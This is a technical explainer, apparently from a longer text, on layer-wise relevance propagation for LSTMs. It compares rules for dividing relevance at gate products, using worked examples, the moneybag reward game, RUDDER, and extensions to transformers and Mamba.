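Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and traces it back to the inputs, so it scores all the words of a sentence with one forward and one backward pass. Contextual decomposition has to run through the network again for every phrase. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed LRP for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Those classifiers consist mainly of stacked weighted sums. An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, so researchers had to devise new rules for those products, and the rules they proposed give quite different results.

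### Handing the score down

After an ordinary forward pass, LRP sets the relevance of one output neuron, the one for the class to be explained, equal to its score $S_k$. All other output neurons get zero. Every neuron then hands its relevance to the neurons that feed it. If $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ is the amount that neuron $k$ sends down to neuron $j$, two equations govern the process:

$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}.$$

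Neuron $k$ redistributes all of its relevance, and the relevance of neuron $j$ is the sum of the shares it receives. The total relevance is therefore the same in every layer, and the relevances of the inputs add up to the score. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* compares this property, called conservation, to Kirchhoff's law for electric circuits. It resembles the completeness of integrated gradients, except that integrated gradients' attributions sum to the difference between the score and the score of a baseline input.

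Conservation alone is a weak requirement, since a rule that assigned the entire score to the first word of every sentence would satisfy it. LRP is defined mostly by how each type of layer divides the relevance it receives.

To apply relevance propagation to an LSTM, one unrolls the network in time, so that each time step becomes a few more layers. The backward pass ends by giving a relevance to each dimension of each word embedding, and a word's score is the sum over its dimensions (60 in the network that Arras and colleagues explained). Arras and colleagues recommend explaining the predicted class, even if it is wrong, because they found those heatmaps more helpful than heatmaps for the true class. One backward pass scores every word for a single class, whereas one pass of CD scores a single phrase for all classes.

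### Weighted sums and the epsilon rule

Let a neuron compute $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$, where $a_j$ are the values of the neurons below it, $w_{jk}$ the weights and $b_k$ the bias. The epsilon rule divides the neuron's relevance in proportion to the terms of this sum:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k.$$

The small positive number $\epsilon$ is a stabiliser. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2.99 to a sum of 0.01, and the sum has a relevance of 1. Without a stabiliser, the inputs would receive 300 and −299. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the value that Arras and colleagues used on film reviews, they receive about 273 and −272, which add up to 0.91, and the stabiliser absorbs the other 0.09. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the shares shrink to about 14.3 and −14.2, and the stabiliser absorbs 95% of the relevance. A larger stabiliser therefore keeps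 the shares smaller but conserves less relevance, and the loss is greatest where positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

Biases absorb relevance as well. One can picture the bias as an extra input neuron that always has the value 1. It receives its share like any other input, but nothing lies below it, so the relevance stays there. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues tried an alternative. They added a portion of the stabiliser and the bias to each of the $N$ inputs:

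$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk} + \frac{1}{N}\big(\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_k) + \delta\, b_k\big)}{z_k + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k.$$

Setting $\delta = 1$ conserves relevance exactly, while with $\delta = 0$ the bias keeps its share. Suppose two inputs contribute 0.6 and 0.2, the bias is 0.2, the relevance is 1 and the stabiliser is negligible. With $\delta = 0$, the inputs receive 0.6 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 is lost to the bias. With $\delta = 1$, they receive 0.7 and 0.3, which sum to 1, but an input with a value of zero would also receive 0.1 despite contributing nothing. Arras, Montavon and colleagues made $\delta = 0$ their default.

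An activation function such as tanh has one input and one output, so LRP passes the relevance through unchanged. The flat part of the curve, which gave "good" a score near zero under gradient × input, therefore doesn't reduce the relevance.

The sigmoid is harder to handle because a gate is half open when the weighted sum beneath it is zero. If a gate in that state receives relevance, there is no input below to pass it to, so the stabiliser absorbs all of it. It therefore matters a good deal whether gates receive relevance.

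### Four ways to divide a product

A gate with value $a_g$ multiplies a signal with value $a_s$ to give the product $a_p = a_g a_s$. Relevance $R_p$ reaches the product from above, and the propagation rule must divide it between the two factors.

When relevance reaches the product of a gate and a signal, it has to be divided between them. Arras, Montavon and colleagues gave all of it to the signal in 2017. In the same year, Ding, Liu and colleagues, in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, divided it in proportion to the values of the gate and the signal. Their network translated Chinese into English with gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and they used relevance to look for the causes of errors such as omitted or repeated words. They support the rule with individual examples but don't argue for it. *RUDDER* (2018), a method for assigning credit when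 rewards in reinforcement learning come late, used both the proportional rule and an equal split. Arras and colleagues later added a version of the proportional rule that uses absolute values.

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all (LRP-all) | $0$ | $R_p$ |
| Proportional (LRP-prop) | $\frac{a_g}{a_g + a_s} R_p$ | $\frac{a_s}{a_g + a_s} R_p$ |
| Absolute value (LRP-abs) | $\frac{\lvert a_g \rvert}{\lvert a_g \rvert + \lvert a_s \rvert} R_p$ | $\frac{\lvert a_s \rvert}{\lvert a_g \rvert + \lvert a_s \rvert} R_p$ |
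| Equal split (LRP-half) | $\frac{1}{2} R_p$ | $\frac{1}{2} R_p$ |

All four conserve relevance at the product (stabilisers aside), so conservation can't decide between them.

The proportional rule takes its form from the epsilon rule, but the analogy is poor. The epsilon rule divides by a weighted sum that the network computes, but the network never adds a gate to its signal, so $a_g + a_s$ has no meaning in the forward pass. The sum can also be close to zero, because a gate is always positive and a signal is often negative. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.51, the signal would receive 51 times the relevance of the product and the gate −50 times. In the sentiment experiments of *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, this rule needed a stabiliser of 0.2, which is 200 times the value that sufficed elsewhere.

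Splitting relevance in proportion to absolute values prevents the explosion, but it still oddly compares the size of the gate with that of the signal. If a gate is fully open at 1 and the signal is 0.1, the gate receives 91% of the relevance although it passed the signal through unchanged. The equal split ignores size and gives each factor half, since both are equally necessary to the product.

### Two arguments for giving the signal everything

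Signal-take-all gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, but the gate's value still influences the signal's score. Arras, Montavon and colleagues argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product of gate and signal small, so the product contributes little to the cell state and receives little of the cell state's relevance under the epsilon rule. They also argue that gates are designed to control the flow of information and are not themselves information.

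*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) puts the same idea more mechanically, by treating the gates as weights that happen to change from step to step. The update $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t g_t$ is then an ordinary weighted sum. Dropping the stabiliser, the epsilon rule gives, for each unit,

$$R(c_{t-1} \leftarrow c_t) = \frac{f_t\, c_{t-1}}{c_t}\, R(c_t), \qquad R(g_t) = \frac{i_t\, g_t}{c_t}\, R(c_t).$$

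The signal's relevance then passes through its tanh to the current word and the previous hidden state:

$$R(x_t) = \frac{W_g x_t}{z_t}\, R(g_t), \qquad R(h_{t-1}) = \frac{V_g h_{t-1}}{z_t}\, R(g_t), \qquad z_t = W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g.$$

These formulas are for a single unit. With several units, each unit distributes its relevance separately, and the shares that reach the same input are added. The relevance of $h_{t-1}$ passes through the output gate's product to $c_{t-1}$, and the process repeats one step earlier. No relevance enters a sigmoid, which avoids the problem with zero inputs.

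This argument shows only that the rule takes the gate's value into account, not that it properly credits the words that set the gate. A word that acts only by opening or closing gates receives no relevance under this rule, however much it changed the output.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* offers a more theoretical justification, based on deep Taylor decomposition. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by its value there plus the slope times the distance from that point. Deep Taylor decomposition treats a neuron's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below, picks a point where that function is zero (a root point), and uses the slope terms as the shares of relevance passed down to that layer. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that this reproduces one of the standard LRP rules in networks of rectified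 linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The derivation assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant.

For a gated product the corresponding model is

$$\hat R_p(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g) \cdot \tanh(z_s) \cdot \kappa_p,$$

where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the sums inside the gate and the signal, and $\kappa_p$ is a constant that makes the model match the actual relevance. A sigmoid is never exactly zero, so the function can be zero only where $z_s = 0$. The nearest root point keeps the gate as it is and sets the signal to zero. The slope terms at that point are

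$$R_g = \sigma'(z_g) \cdot \tanh(0) \cdot \kappa_p \cdot (z_g - z_g) = 0, \qquad R_s = \sigma(z_g) \cdot \tanh'(0) \cdot \kappa_p \cdot z_s = \sigma(z_g)\, z_s\, \kappa_p.$$

The gate receives no relevance, as signal-take-all requires, but the signal's share contains $z_s$ where the relevance to be divided contains $\tanh(z_s)$. For "good" in the two-word network, $z_s$ is 2 and its tanh is 0.96, so the slope term is about 0.37 when only 0.18 is available. The two amounts are equal if the signal uses the identity or a ReLU in place of the tanh, as *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* acknowledges. In a standard LSTM, the argument supports giving the gate zero relevance, and the rule then assigns all the available relevance to the signal.

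The gate's zero relevance is also less informative than it looks, because a first-order expansion can't divide the effect of an interaction between gate and signal. Even if the root point sets the gate's input to zero as well as the signal's, the gate's slope term still vanishes because it contains the factor tanh(0). The effect of moving the gate appears in the second-order term, which involves both inputs, and deep Taylor decomposition leaves such terms out.

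### What the forget gates do to early words

With signal-take-all, the backward pass through the memory has a simple closed form. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* derives it for a simplified LSTM whose signal $g_t$ depends on the current word but not on the previous hidden state. The memory at each step then receives relevance only from the memory at the next step.

Let $\kappa = R(c_T)/c_T$ be the relevance of the final cell state per unit of its value. The formulas above give $R(g_T) = i_T g_T\, \kappa$ for the last word's content and $R(c_{T-1}) = f_T\, c_{T-1}\, \kappa$ for the older memory. At step $T-1$ the relevance per unit is therefore $f_T \kappa$. At step $T-2$ it is $f_T f_{T-1} \kappa$, and so on back to the beginning:

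$$R(g_t) = \kappa \cdot \Big(\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s\Big) \cdot i_t\, g_t.$$

A word's relevance is the content it put into the memory, reduced by every later forget gate and multiplied by a constant $\kappa$ that all the words share. Without $\kappa$, this is the quantity $e_t$ from the additive cell decomposition of Murdoch and Szlam, so both methods compute the same value for what is left of each word in the memory. They differ in how they treat the last tanh. Murdoch and Szlam add the words' contents one at a time and credit each word with the resulting change in the tanh, while LRP divides the tanh's final value among the words in proportion to their contents.

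Forget gates are at most 1, so their product shrinks as the number of steps grows. If the forget gate stays at 0.9 over a 20-word sentence, the first word's content is multiplied by $0.9^{19}$, or about 14%, and the last word's content by 1. At 0.7, the first word's factor is about 0.1%. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* concludes that only the most recent steps receive relevance unless the forget gate equals 1.

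If the network really has forgotten the word, this is not a defect of the method, because the relevance reflects the 14% that remains in memory. In an ordinary LSTM, the loss is also smaller than the formula suggests. The hidden state feeds the signal at the next step, so an early word can shape content that enters the memory later, and relevance flows back to the word along that path. In a two-directional LSTM, such as the one Arras and colleagues explained, the second LSTM reads the sentence from end to start and so processes the first word last.

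In the three-word example, the last word closed the forget gate and erased most of the memory. LRP gives the three words relevances of −0.04, +0.02 and 0, the same as the additive cell decomposition does. These relevances correctly account for the score that is left, but they do not show that the last word erased the rest.

### "Not good", run backwards

In the two-word network only the input gate matters, and no bias absorbs any relevance. The score of −0.20 passes through the final tanh to the cell state. The cell state is the sum of −0.38, which came from "not", and +0.18, which came from "good". As fractions of the total these are 1.92 and −0.92. Multiplying each by the score, before rounding, gives

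$$R(\text{"not"}) = -0.38, \qquad R(\text{"good"}) = +0.18,$$

and signal-take-all passes both amounts through the signals to the embeddings without further loss.

"Not" alone would score −0.36 and "good" alone +0.45. Relevance propagation thus gives "not" almost its full separate score, but gives "good" less than half of the score it would have alone. It assigns nearly all of the −0.28 interaction to "good", whose gate closed, rather than to "not", which closed that gate.

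The other three rules send some of the relevance of "good" through the gate to the hidden state after "not". An equal split gives +0.09 to the signal of "good" and sends +0.09 back towards "not". At the first step, this relevance is split again between the signal of "not" and the input gate that the signal passed through. Nothing had set that gate, because the hidden state before the first word is zero, so any relevance sent to it is lost.

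| Rule | "not" | "good" | Lost in the first input gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | −0.38 | +0.18 | 0 |
| Proportional | −1.01 | +0.15 | +0.66 |
| Absolute value | −0.21 | +0.15 | −0.14 |
| Equal split | −0.14 | +0.09 | −0.14 |

Each row adds up to the score of −0.20, apart from rounding. The proportional rule more than doubles the relevance of "not" and offsets this by assigning a large positive relevance to a gate that no word influenced. This happens because the rule adds a gate of 0.50 to a signal of −0.76.

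A stranger problem is that the equal split returns +0.09 towards "not", even though "not" reduced the contribution of "good" from +0.48 to +0.18 and so worked against a positive score. The absolute-value rule has the same fault, and so does the proportional rule in this case. A gate's value is positive whether it has just opened or just closed, so its share of the relevance takes the sign of the product. These rules treat the gate according to its current value of 0.19 and ignore its fall from 0.50, which is how "not" affected the score.

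A rule that measures change from a reference does better on this point. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which explains image models with input-dependent memory updates, compares each factor with its value on a reference input. For a product $y = ab$ with reference values $a_0$ and $b_0$, the change in $y$ is $b_0 \Delta a + a_0 \Delta b + \Delta a\, \Delta b$. Each factor receives the term in which only it changes, plus half of the joint term. In the two-word network, with zero embeddings as the reference, the gate changes by −0.31 and the signal by 0.96. The joint term is −0.30, and half of it, −0.15, goes to the gate and from there back to "not". The words' scores become −0.52 and +0.33, close to the −0.55 and +0.35 of integrated gradients. Unlike ordinary LRP scores, however, these scores depend on the reference.

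Signal-take-all accounts for context better in a full LSTM than in the two-word network. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* reports that, in its 2017 heatmaps for the class "very negative", "not" and "n't" received negative relevance before words such as "horrible" and positive relevance before words such as "good". Arras and colleagues later averaged relevances over 213 two-word phrases in which a negation preceded a positive word and the network predicted "negative". The negation received 2.5 on average and the positive word −1.4. Neither study passed relevance through the gates, but relevance could still flow to the hidden state through the signal. The backward-reading half of the network reads "good" before "not", so the signal it computes for "not" can depend on "good". The two-word network has no connection from the hidden state to the signal, since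 its only recurrent weight leads to the input gate.

### When LRP is the same as gradient × input

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proved that LRP with the epsilon rule reduces to gradient × input if all activation functions are piecewise linear, the biases are included in the denominators, and the stabiliser goes to zero. With ReLUs, this happens because an active unit has a slope of 1 and so passes the gradient unchanged, as LRP passes relevance, while both methods give zero for an inactive unit.

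*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) extended the result to other activation functions. It proved that, in networks without products, LRP with the epsilon rule always equals the input times a modified gradient that uses the ratio $f(z)/z$ in place of the slope $f'(z)$ of each activation function. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are the same. For a tanh, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$. For "good" this average is 0.48, while the slope at $z$ is 0.07, which explains nearly all of the difference between the +0.18 that LRP gives "good" and the +0.03 that gradient × input gives it.

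For a sigmoid, the ratio has no such interpretation, because the sigmoid does not pass through zero. The ratio is about 50 at $z = 0.01$ and about −50 at $z = -0.01$. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoid activations and concentrated the relevance on a few inputs.

Gate products are the other reason the equivalence fails in an LSTM. The derivative of $a_g a_s$ with respect to the gate $a_g$ is $a_s$, and multiplying it by the gate gives $a_g a_s$. The same holds for the signal $a_s$, so gradient × input credits each factor with the whole product and the total doubles. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) prove this doubling for the gates of Mamba, a newer type of sequence model, and show that the input attributions of plain gradient × input differ greatly from the output score.

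The two-word network is small enough that we can separate the two effects by changing how we treat the tanh and the products, one at a time.

| Treatment of tanh | Treatment of the gate product | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | Ordinary gradient (gradient × input) | −0.31 | +0.03 | −0.28 |
| Slope | Gate held constant | −0.20 | +0.03 | −0.18 |
| Ratio $f(z)/z$ | Ordinary gradient | −0.20 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
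| Ratio $f(z)/z$ | Gate held constant (signal-take-all) | −0.38 | +0.18 | −0.20 |

Only the last row adds up to the score of −0.20. In the third row, the signal of "good" receives +0.18 from the product, and the gate receives another +0.18. The gate's +0.18 then propagates back to "not" and cancels about half of that word's relevance.

The third row matters because it describes what Ancona and colleagues did when they compared attribution methods on several networks, including an LSTM trained on IMDB film reviews. They replaced the slopes of the activation functions with ratios and used ordinary backpropagation for the products. They then measured how well the attributions of a random set of inputs predicted the change in the score when those inputs were removed. They recognised that products cause problems, at least for DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP that measures every neuron against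 a reference. In their example, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ has the value 3 at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, but DeepLIFT with a reference of zero assigns 3 to each input.

Arras and colleagues object that this way of handling products violates conservation, so the results for recurrent networks are not conclusive about LRP. They are right on this narrow point, because the comparison did not use the LRP they had proposed for LSTMs, and a poor result for a different method would be little evidence about signal-take-all. Ancona and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the method can work on LSTMs with an adjusted rule for products and without the critical activation functions. But the objection doesn't show that signal-take-all is faithful, since the proportional, absolute-value and equal rules also conserve relevance at products and did much worse in tests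 on standard LSTMs.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that signal-take-all is equivalent to gradient × input on a network in which the gate is treated as a constant during the backward pass. Deep-learning libraries have a standard operation for this, called detaching. With the gates detached and the slopes of the tanh functions replaced by ratios, gradient × input gives the last row of the table. Ancona and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic when they also complained that a special rule for products no longer fits their modified gradient and requires custom code.

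Rezaei Jafari and colleagues implement their rules for Mamba in the same way, but they use more than one rule. Mamba updates its memory by multiplying the old state and the new input by coefficients that depend on the input, much as an LSTM does with its forget and input gates. They hold these coefficients constant, which amounts to signal-take-all. A second gate multiplies the output of the memory, and there they hold half of the product constant, so that each factor receives half of the relevance. They also tried holding one factor constant at this gate, as in the rest of the model, but the equal split gave better explanations.

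## When should a gate itself receive credit?

Signal-take-all gives gates no relevance on the grounds that they control the flow of information without being information themselves. But the network computes each gate from its inputs, and training can make a gate carry information that helps the prediction. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues built a small game in which this happens.

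### The moneybag

In the game, an agent moves left or right on a one-dimensional grid and can pick up a moneybag and coins. Only coins picked up after the moneybag count, and the agent receives its whole reward at the end of the episode. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict this final reward from a step-by-step record of the episode. Each step had four binary features, one each for the moneybag, a coin, a left move and a right move.

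The LSTM had no forget gate or output gate. Its signal depended only on the current step, and its input gate depended only on the memory cells' output from the previous step. After training, LRP was run backwards from the predicted reward several times, and only the rule for the product of input gate and signal changed between runs.

Signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. The LSTM had stored the moneybag in its memory and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter, so the moneybag affected the prediction only through a gate. The proportional rule and the equal split both gave relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it. Under these two rules, some relevance stayed inside the LSTM, particularly at the input gate of the first step. No earlier event had set that gate, so the relevance could not be passed further back.

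In an illustrative network with two memory cells, the first cell outputs $y = 1$ once the agent has the moneybag and $y = 0$ before. The second cell counts coins. Its signal is 1 for each coin, and its input gate is $\sigma(8y - 4)$, which is 0.02 without the moneybag and 0.98 with it. The second cell's content is the predicted reward. After three coins, the prediction is 2.95 if the agent picked up the moneybag first and 0.05 without the moneybag.

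| Rule | Moneybag | Three coins together | Bias of the input gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | +2.95 | 0 |
| Equal split | +2.95 | +1.47 | −1.47 |

The equal split sends half of the 2.95, or 1.47, to the gates. The epsilon rule divides this in proportion to the terms of the gate's sum, which are 8 from the moneybag and −4 from the bias, so the moneybag receives 2.95 and the bias receives −1.47. The relevances of the moneybag and the coins therefore add up to 4.42, one and a half times the prediction. The proportional rule gives nearly the same numbers here because gate and signal are both close to 1.

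The equal split identifies the moneybag as relevant but overstates the total relevance. Signal-take-all preserves the total but misses the moneybag, even though the prediction would be almost zero without it. Someone who wants to know why the agent earned its reward would probably prefer the equal split.

The experiment is a clear but small counterexample, since it shows the relevances for single episodes, not an average over many. The LSTM's design also meant that the moneybag could influence how later coins were counted only through the gate. In a standard LSTM, the signal also depends on the hidden state, so an earlier event can receive relevance through the signal even if the gates receive none.

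Standard LSTMs may have the same problem. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues also trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers. Signal-take-all explained the networks with a single memory cell well, but its results got worse with more cells. They suspect that the larger networks stored some of the numbers in their gates, and they note that this can also happen in the addition task when all the numbers are positive. A sigmoid gate can store the size of a number but not a minus sign, which may be why networks trained on signed numbers kept the information in the signal.

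### RUDDER: attribution as a source of rewards

The moneybag game is a small example of a standard problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. If a reward arrives long after the action that caused it, the agent has to work out which action deserves the credit. An action's value (its Q-value) is the immediate reward plus the expected future reward. When rewards are delayed, nearly all of this value is expected future reward, and estimating it requires averaging over a very large number of possible futures.

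*RUDDER* moves the reward to the steps that were responsible for it. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues prove that an agent has the same optimal policies before and after such a redistribution, provided each episode's total reward stays the same. A poor attribution can therefore slow learning down, but it doesn't change which behaviour is best. In an ideal redistribution, the expected reward of each step is the change in Q-value since the step before:

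$$r_t = \tilde q_t - \tilde q_{t-1},$$

where $r_t$ is that expected reward and $\tilde q_t$ is the Q-value of the state and action at step $t$ under the original, delayed reward. After this change the expected future reward is zero, and the agent can learn how actions compare by averaging their immediate rewards.

To approximate this, an LSTM learns to predict an episode's total reward from its states and actions, and an attribution method divides the prediction among the steps. An extra reward at the end makes up for any error in the prediction. For the attribution method, Arjona-Medina and colleagues discuss LRP, integrated gradients and the difference between consecutive predictions. They prefer the last because they expect the other two to produce rewards that vary a lot. LRP and integrated gradients use information from later in the episode, so the reward for a step can depend on what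 happened after it.

All the experiments in RUDDER's main paper use differences of predictions, so their results are not evidence for any LRP rule. A later re-implementation in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) disables the forget and output gates of an LSTM with 16 hidden units, and also rewards the agent with the scaled difference between consecutive predictions.

Differences between successive predictions can credit the moneybag without any rule for gates. Suppose an agent earns 1 on average without the moneybag and 3 after picking it up. An LSTM that predicts the final reward after every step then has to raise its prediction from 1 to 3 at the pickup, and the moneybag gets the +2 as credit. If the agent later finds a coin, as expected, the prediction changes little and the coin gets little credit.

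In an LSTM without forget and output gates, this is the same formula as the cell decomposition of Murdoch and Szlam, but the training differs. If the LSTM were trained to be right only at the last step, picking up the moneybag might leave the coin counter and the output unchanged, and cell decomposition would give it no credit. RUDDER trains the LSTM to predict the total at every step, so the output has to reflect the moneybag as soon as it is picked up.

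The attribution can still miss an early action if later states record it. For example, if the last state includes the number of coins in the bag, the LSTM can predict the reward from that state alone. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". They avoid it by giving the LSTM the difference between each step and the previous one, so that no single input sums up the past.

RUDDER was tested on three artificial tasks with delayed rewards and on 52 Atari games. In one of the artificial tasks, the agent has to defuse a time bomb before running away, although running away at once earns small immediate rewards. Over 100 trials for each length of delay, RUDDER reached 90% of the highest expected reward significantly faster than the other methods, and its advantage grew with the delay. The Atari results were more mixed. RUDDER learned faster than a standard baseline on 32 games and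 slower on 20, and its final score was higher on 29 games and lower on 23. Its gains were most prominent in games with long delays, such as Bowling.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the method's assumption that an LSTM should hold useful information about which steps mattered if it predicts the total reward well. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the redistribution can introduce spurious rewards, that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences, and that the extra training may not be worthwhile when rewards aren't delayed.

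### LSTMs redesigned for LRP

One can also change the network instead of the rule. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* proposes three LSTM designs, each simpler than the one before. The first keeps an input gate and an output gate:

$$g_t = a_g\, \sigma(W_g x_t + b_g), \quad i_t = \sigma(V_i h_{t-1} + b_i), \quad o_t = \sigma(V_o h_{t-1} + b_o),$$
$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \quad h_t = o_t \odot a_h \tanh(c_t),$$

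where $a_g$ is a constant of 2, 3 or 4 and $a_h$ is 1, 2 or 4. Each departure from the standard LSTM removes a particular obstacle for the backward pass.

| Change | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No forget gate | Relevance no longer shrinks at every step back in time |
| The signal is never negative | Contributions to the memory can't cancel, so their shares stay stable |
| The signal reads only the current input | The signal's relevance goes to that input and does not spread through the network |
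| The gates read only the hidden state | The current input receives relevance only through the signal |
| Negative biases in the signal and the input gate | The memory doesn't drift upwards |

The drift is a side effect of the non-negative signal. A sigmoid is 0.5 when its input is zero, so with $a_g = 2$ and no biases, an empty input adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the memory at every step. After 100 empty steps, the memory holds 50. With a bias of −5 in the signal and −4 in the input gate, both within the recommended ranges, each empty step adds only about 0.0002. The output gate may also have a negative bias, which lets different memory cells come into use at different times.

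Making the signal a sigmoid also weakens the case for signal-take-all. The derivation from deep Taylor decomposition relied on a point where the tanh of the signal is zero, but a product of two sigmoids is never exactly zero. The product is also symmetric, so you can't tell from its value which factor is the gate. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues say this design suggests a different propagation rule. The proportional rule also becomes safer, because two positive factors always receive shares between 0 and 1.

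The second design also drops the output gate, and it is the one they used for the moneybag. A forget gate can erase an input's contribution long after the input arrives, and an output gate can hide a contribution and reveal it later. Without these two gates, an input's contribution to the memory cell is fixed when it enters. The only product left is the one with the input gate, which makes the moneybag a clean test of the rules.

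The third design has no gates. The memory becomes a plain sum, $c_t = c_{t-1} + g_t$, so LRP never has to divide relevance between the factors of a product. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues write that even this network can solve sequential problems, because its cells can learn different biases and specialise on different time steps. But in a single layer, each term of the sum depends on only one input, so shuffling the inputs leaves the final memory unchanged. Unless the inputs indicate the time or record what has already happened, such a network can't distinguish coins found before the moneybag from coins found after it. It would also give "not good" and "good not" the same score.

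The explanations get simpler partly because the network can do less. The designs may need more memory cells than a standard LSTM for the same problem, and Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues leave the study of the designs' capabilities to future work. All three also lack a forget gate, which mattered a great deal in the comparison by Greff and colleagues. Someone free to train a new network for explanation can weigh these drawbacks, but the designs don't help anyone who has to explain an existing LSTM.

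### Attention weights

Transformers have no LSTM gates, but their attention layers raise the same problem. The output of attention at position $t$ is a weighted sum

$$y_t = \sum_s \alpha_{ts}\, v_s,$$

where the value $v_s$ is a vector computed from position $s$ and the weight $\alpha_{ts}$, between 0 and 1, determines how much of it reaches position $t$. A softmax computes the weights by comparing the positions with one another. The value plays the part of the signal and the weight plays the part of the gate.

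Holding the attention weights constant in the backward pass is a signal-take-all rule, because the values receive all the relevance. A word whose only effect is to direct attention towards another word therefore gets none. Ali and colleagues used this rule when they extended LRP to transformers in 2022. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early implementations also left out the feed-forward blocks between the attention layers. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, splits the relevance equally between weights and values and passes the weights' half back through the softmax, so it can credit a word that only directs attention.

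The equal split takes little extra computation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses a closely related procedure to look for causal links in time series, writes it as the input times a modified gradient. This needs only one backward pass, with small local changes at the nonlinearities, the attention layers and the normalisation layers.

### Mamba uses both answers

For Mamba, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues combine signal-take-all in the memory with an equal split at the gate that follows it. They hold the memory's coefficients constant so that relevance is conserved. If the coefficients vary in the backward pass, gradient × input adds a term for the input's effect on them, and the total no longer matches the output.

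A second branch of the network computes the gate on the memory's output from the current input. Unlike an LSTM's gates, this gate can exceed 1, because it comes from a SiLU, the function $x \cdot \sigma(x)$. The SiLU is itself a product of a number, $x$, and a gate computed from that number, $\sigma(x)$. The method holds $\sigma(x)$ constant, so relevance passes through the SiLU unchanged.

These choices were tested by removing inputs in order of relevance, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up. Each order gives a curve of the predicted class's score, and the faithfulness score is the difference between the areas under the two curves. A random order scores close to zero, and higher is better. The table shows the effect of changing one rule while keeping the others. The networks classify film reviews from SST and images from ImageNet.

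| Treatment of the products | SST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules as proposed | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Ordinary gradient through the SiLU | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Ordinary gradient at the gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate held constant (signal-take-all at the gate) | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Ordinary gradient through the memory's coefficients | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Holding the memory's coefficients constant matters most. Without that rule, the ImageNet score drops almost to that of a random order. But this comparison tests the rule against the ordinary gradient, not an equal split, so it shows that the ordinary gradient handles the memory badly without settling whether the coefficients should receive some of the relevance.

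Of the rules compared for the gate, signal-take-all comes last on both datasets. It does worse than the ordinary gradient, which violates conservation by counting the product twice, so conservation alone doesn't make a ranking of the inputs more faithful. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say the equal split does better because it better preserves the direction of the gradient. Halving the relevance of both factors corrects the doubling without changing their relative sizes, while holding one factor constant removes all the relevance that would pass back through it.

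The opposite choice, giving all the relevance to the gate, was not tested. The memory branch carries information from far back in the sequence, and giving it no relevance would lose that information. But the gate branch also carries information, because it gives the current input a second route to the output. On this evidence, a factor's name is a poor guide to whether it should receive relevance. It is better to ask what information could not be traced back to the input if the factor received none.

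The complete method had the highest faithfulness score on every dataset and model size that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested. On ImageNet it scored 4.715, against 2.676 for an attention-based method designed for Mamba, 2.548 for LRP without the rules for Mamba's products, and −0.018 for gradient × input. These scores come from the method's designers, and the test masks inputs with zeros, which the networks didn't see in training.

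Relevance also reached tokens far back in the text despite the constant coefficients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had a Mamba language model continue 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). The most relevant tokens were mostly among the last few, but some were spread across the whole text. When the model produced "1972" as the year of an album's release, the explanation highlighted dates much earlier in the text.

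### LSTMs inside larger networks

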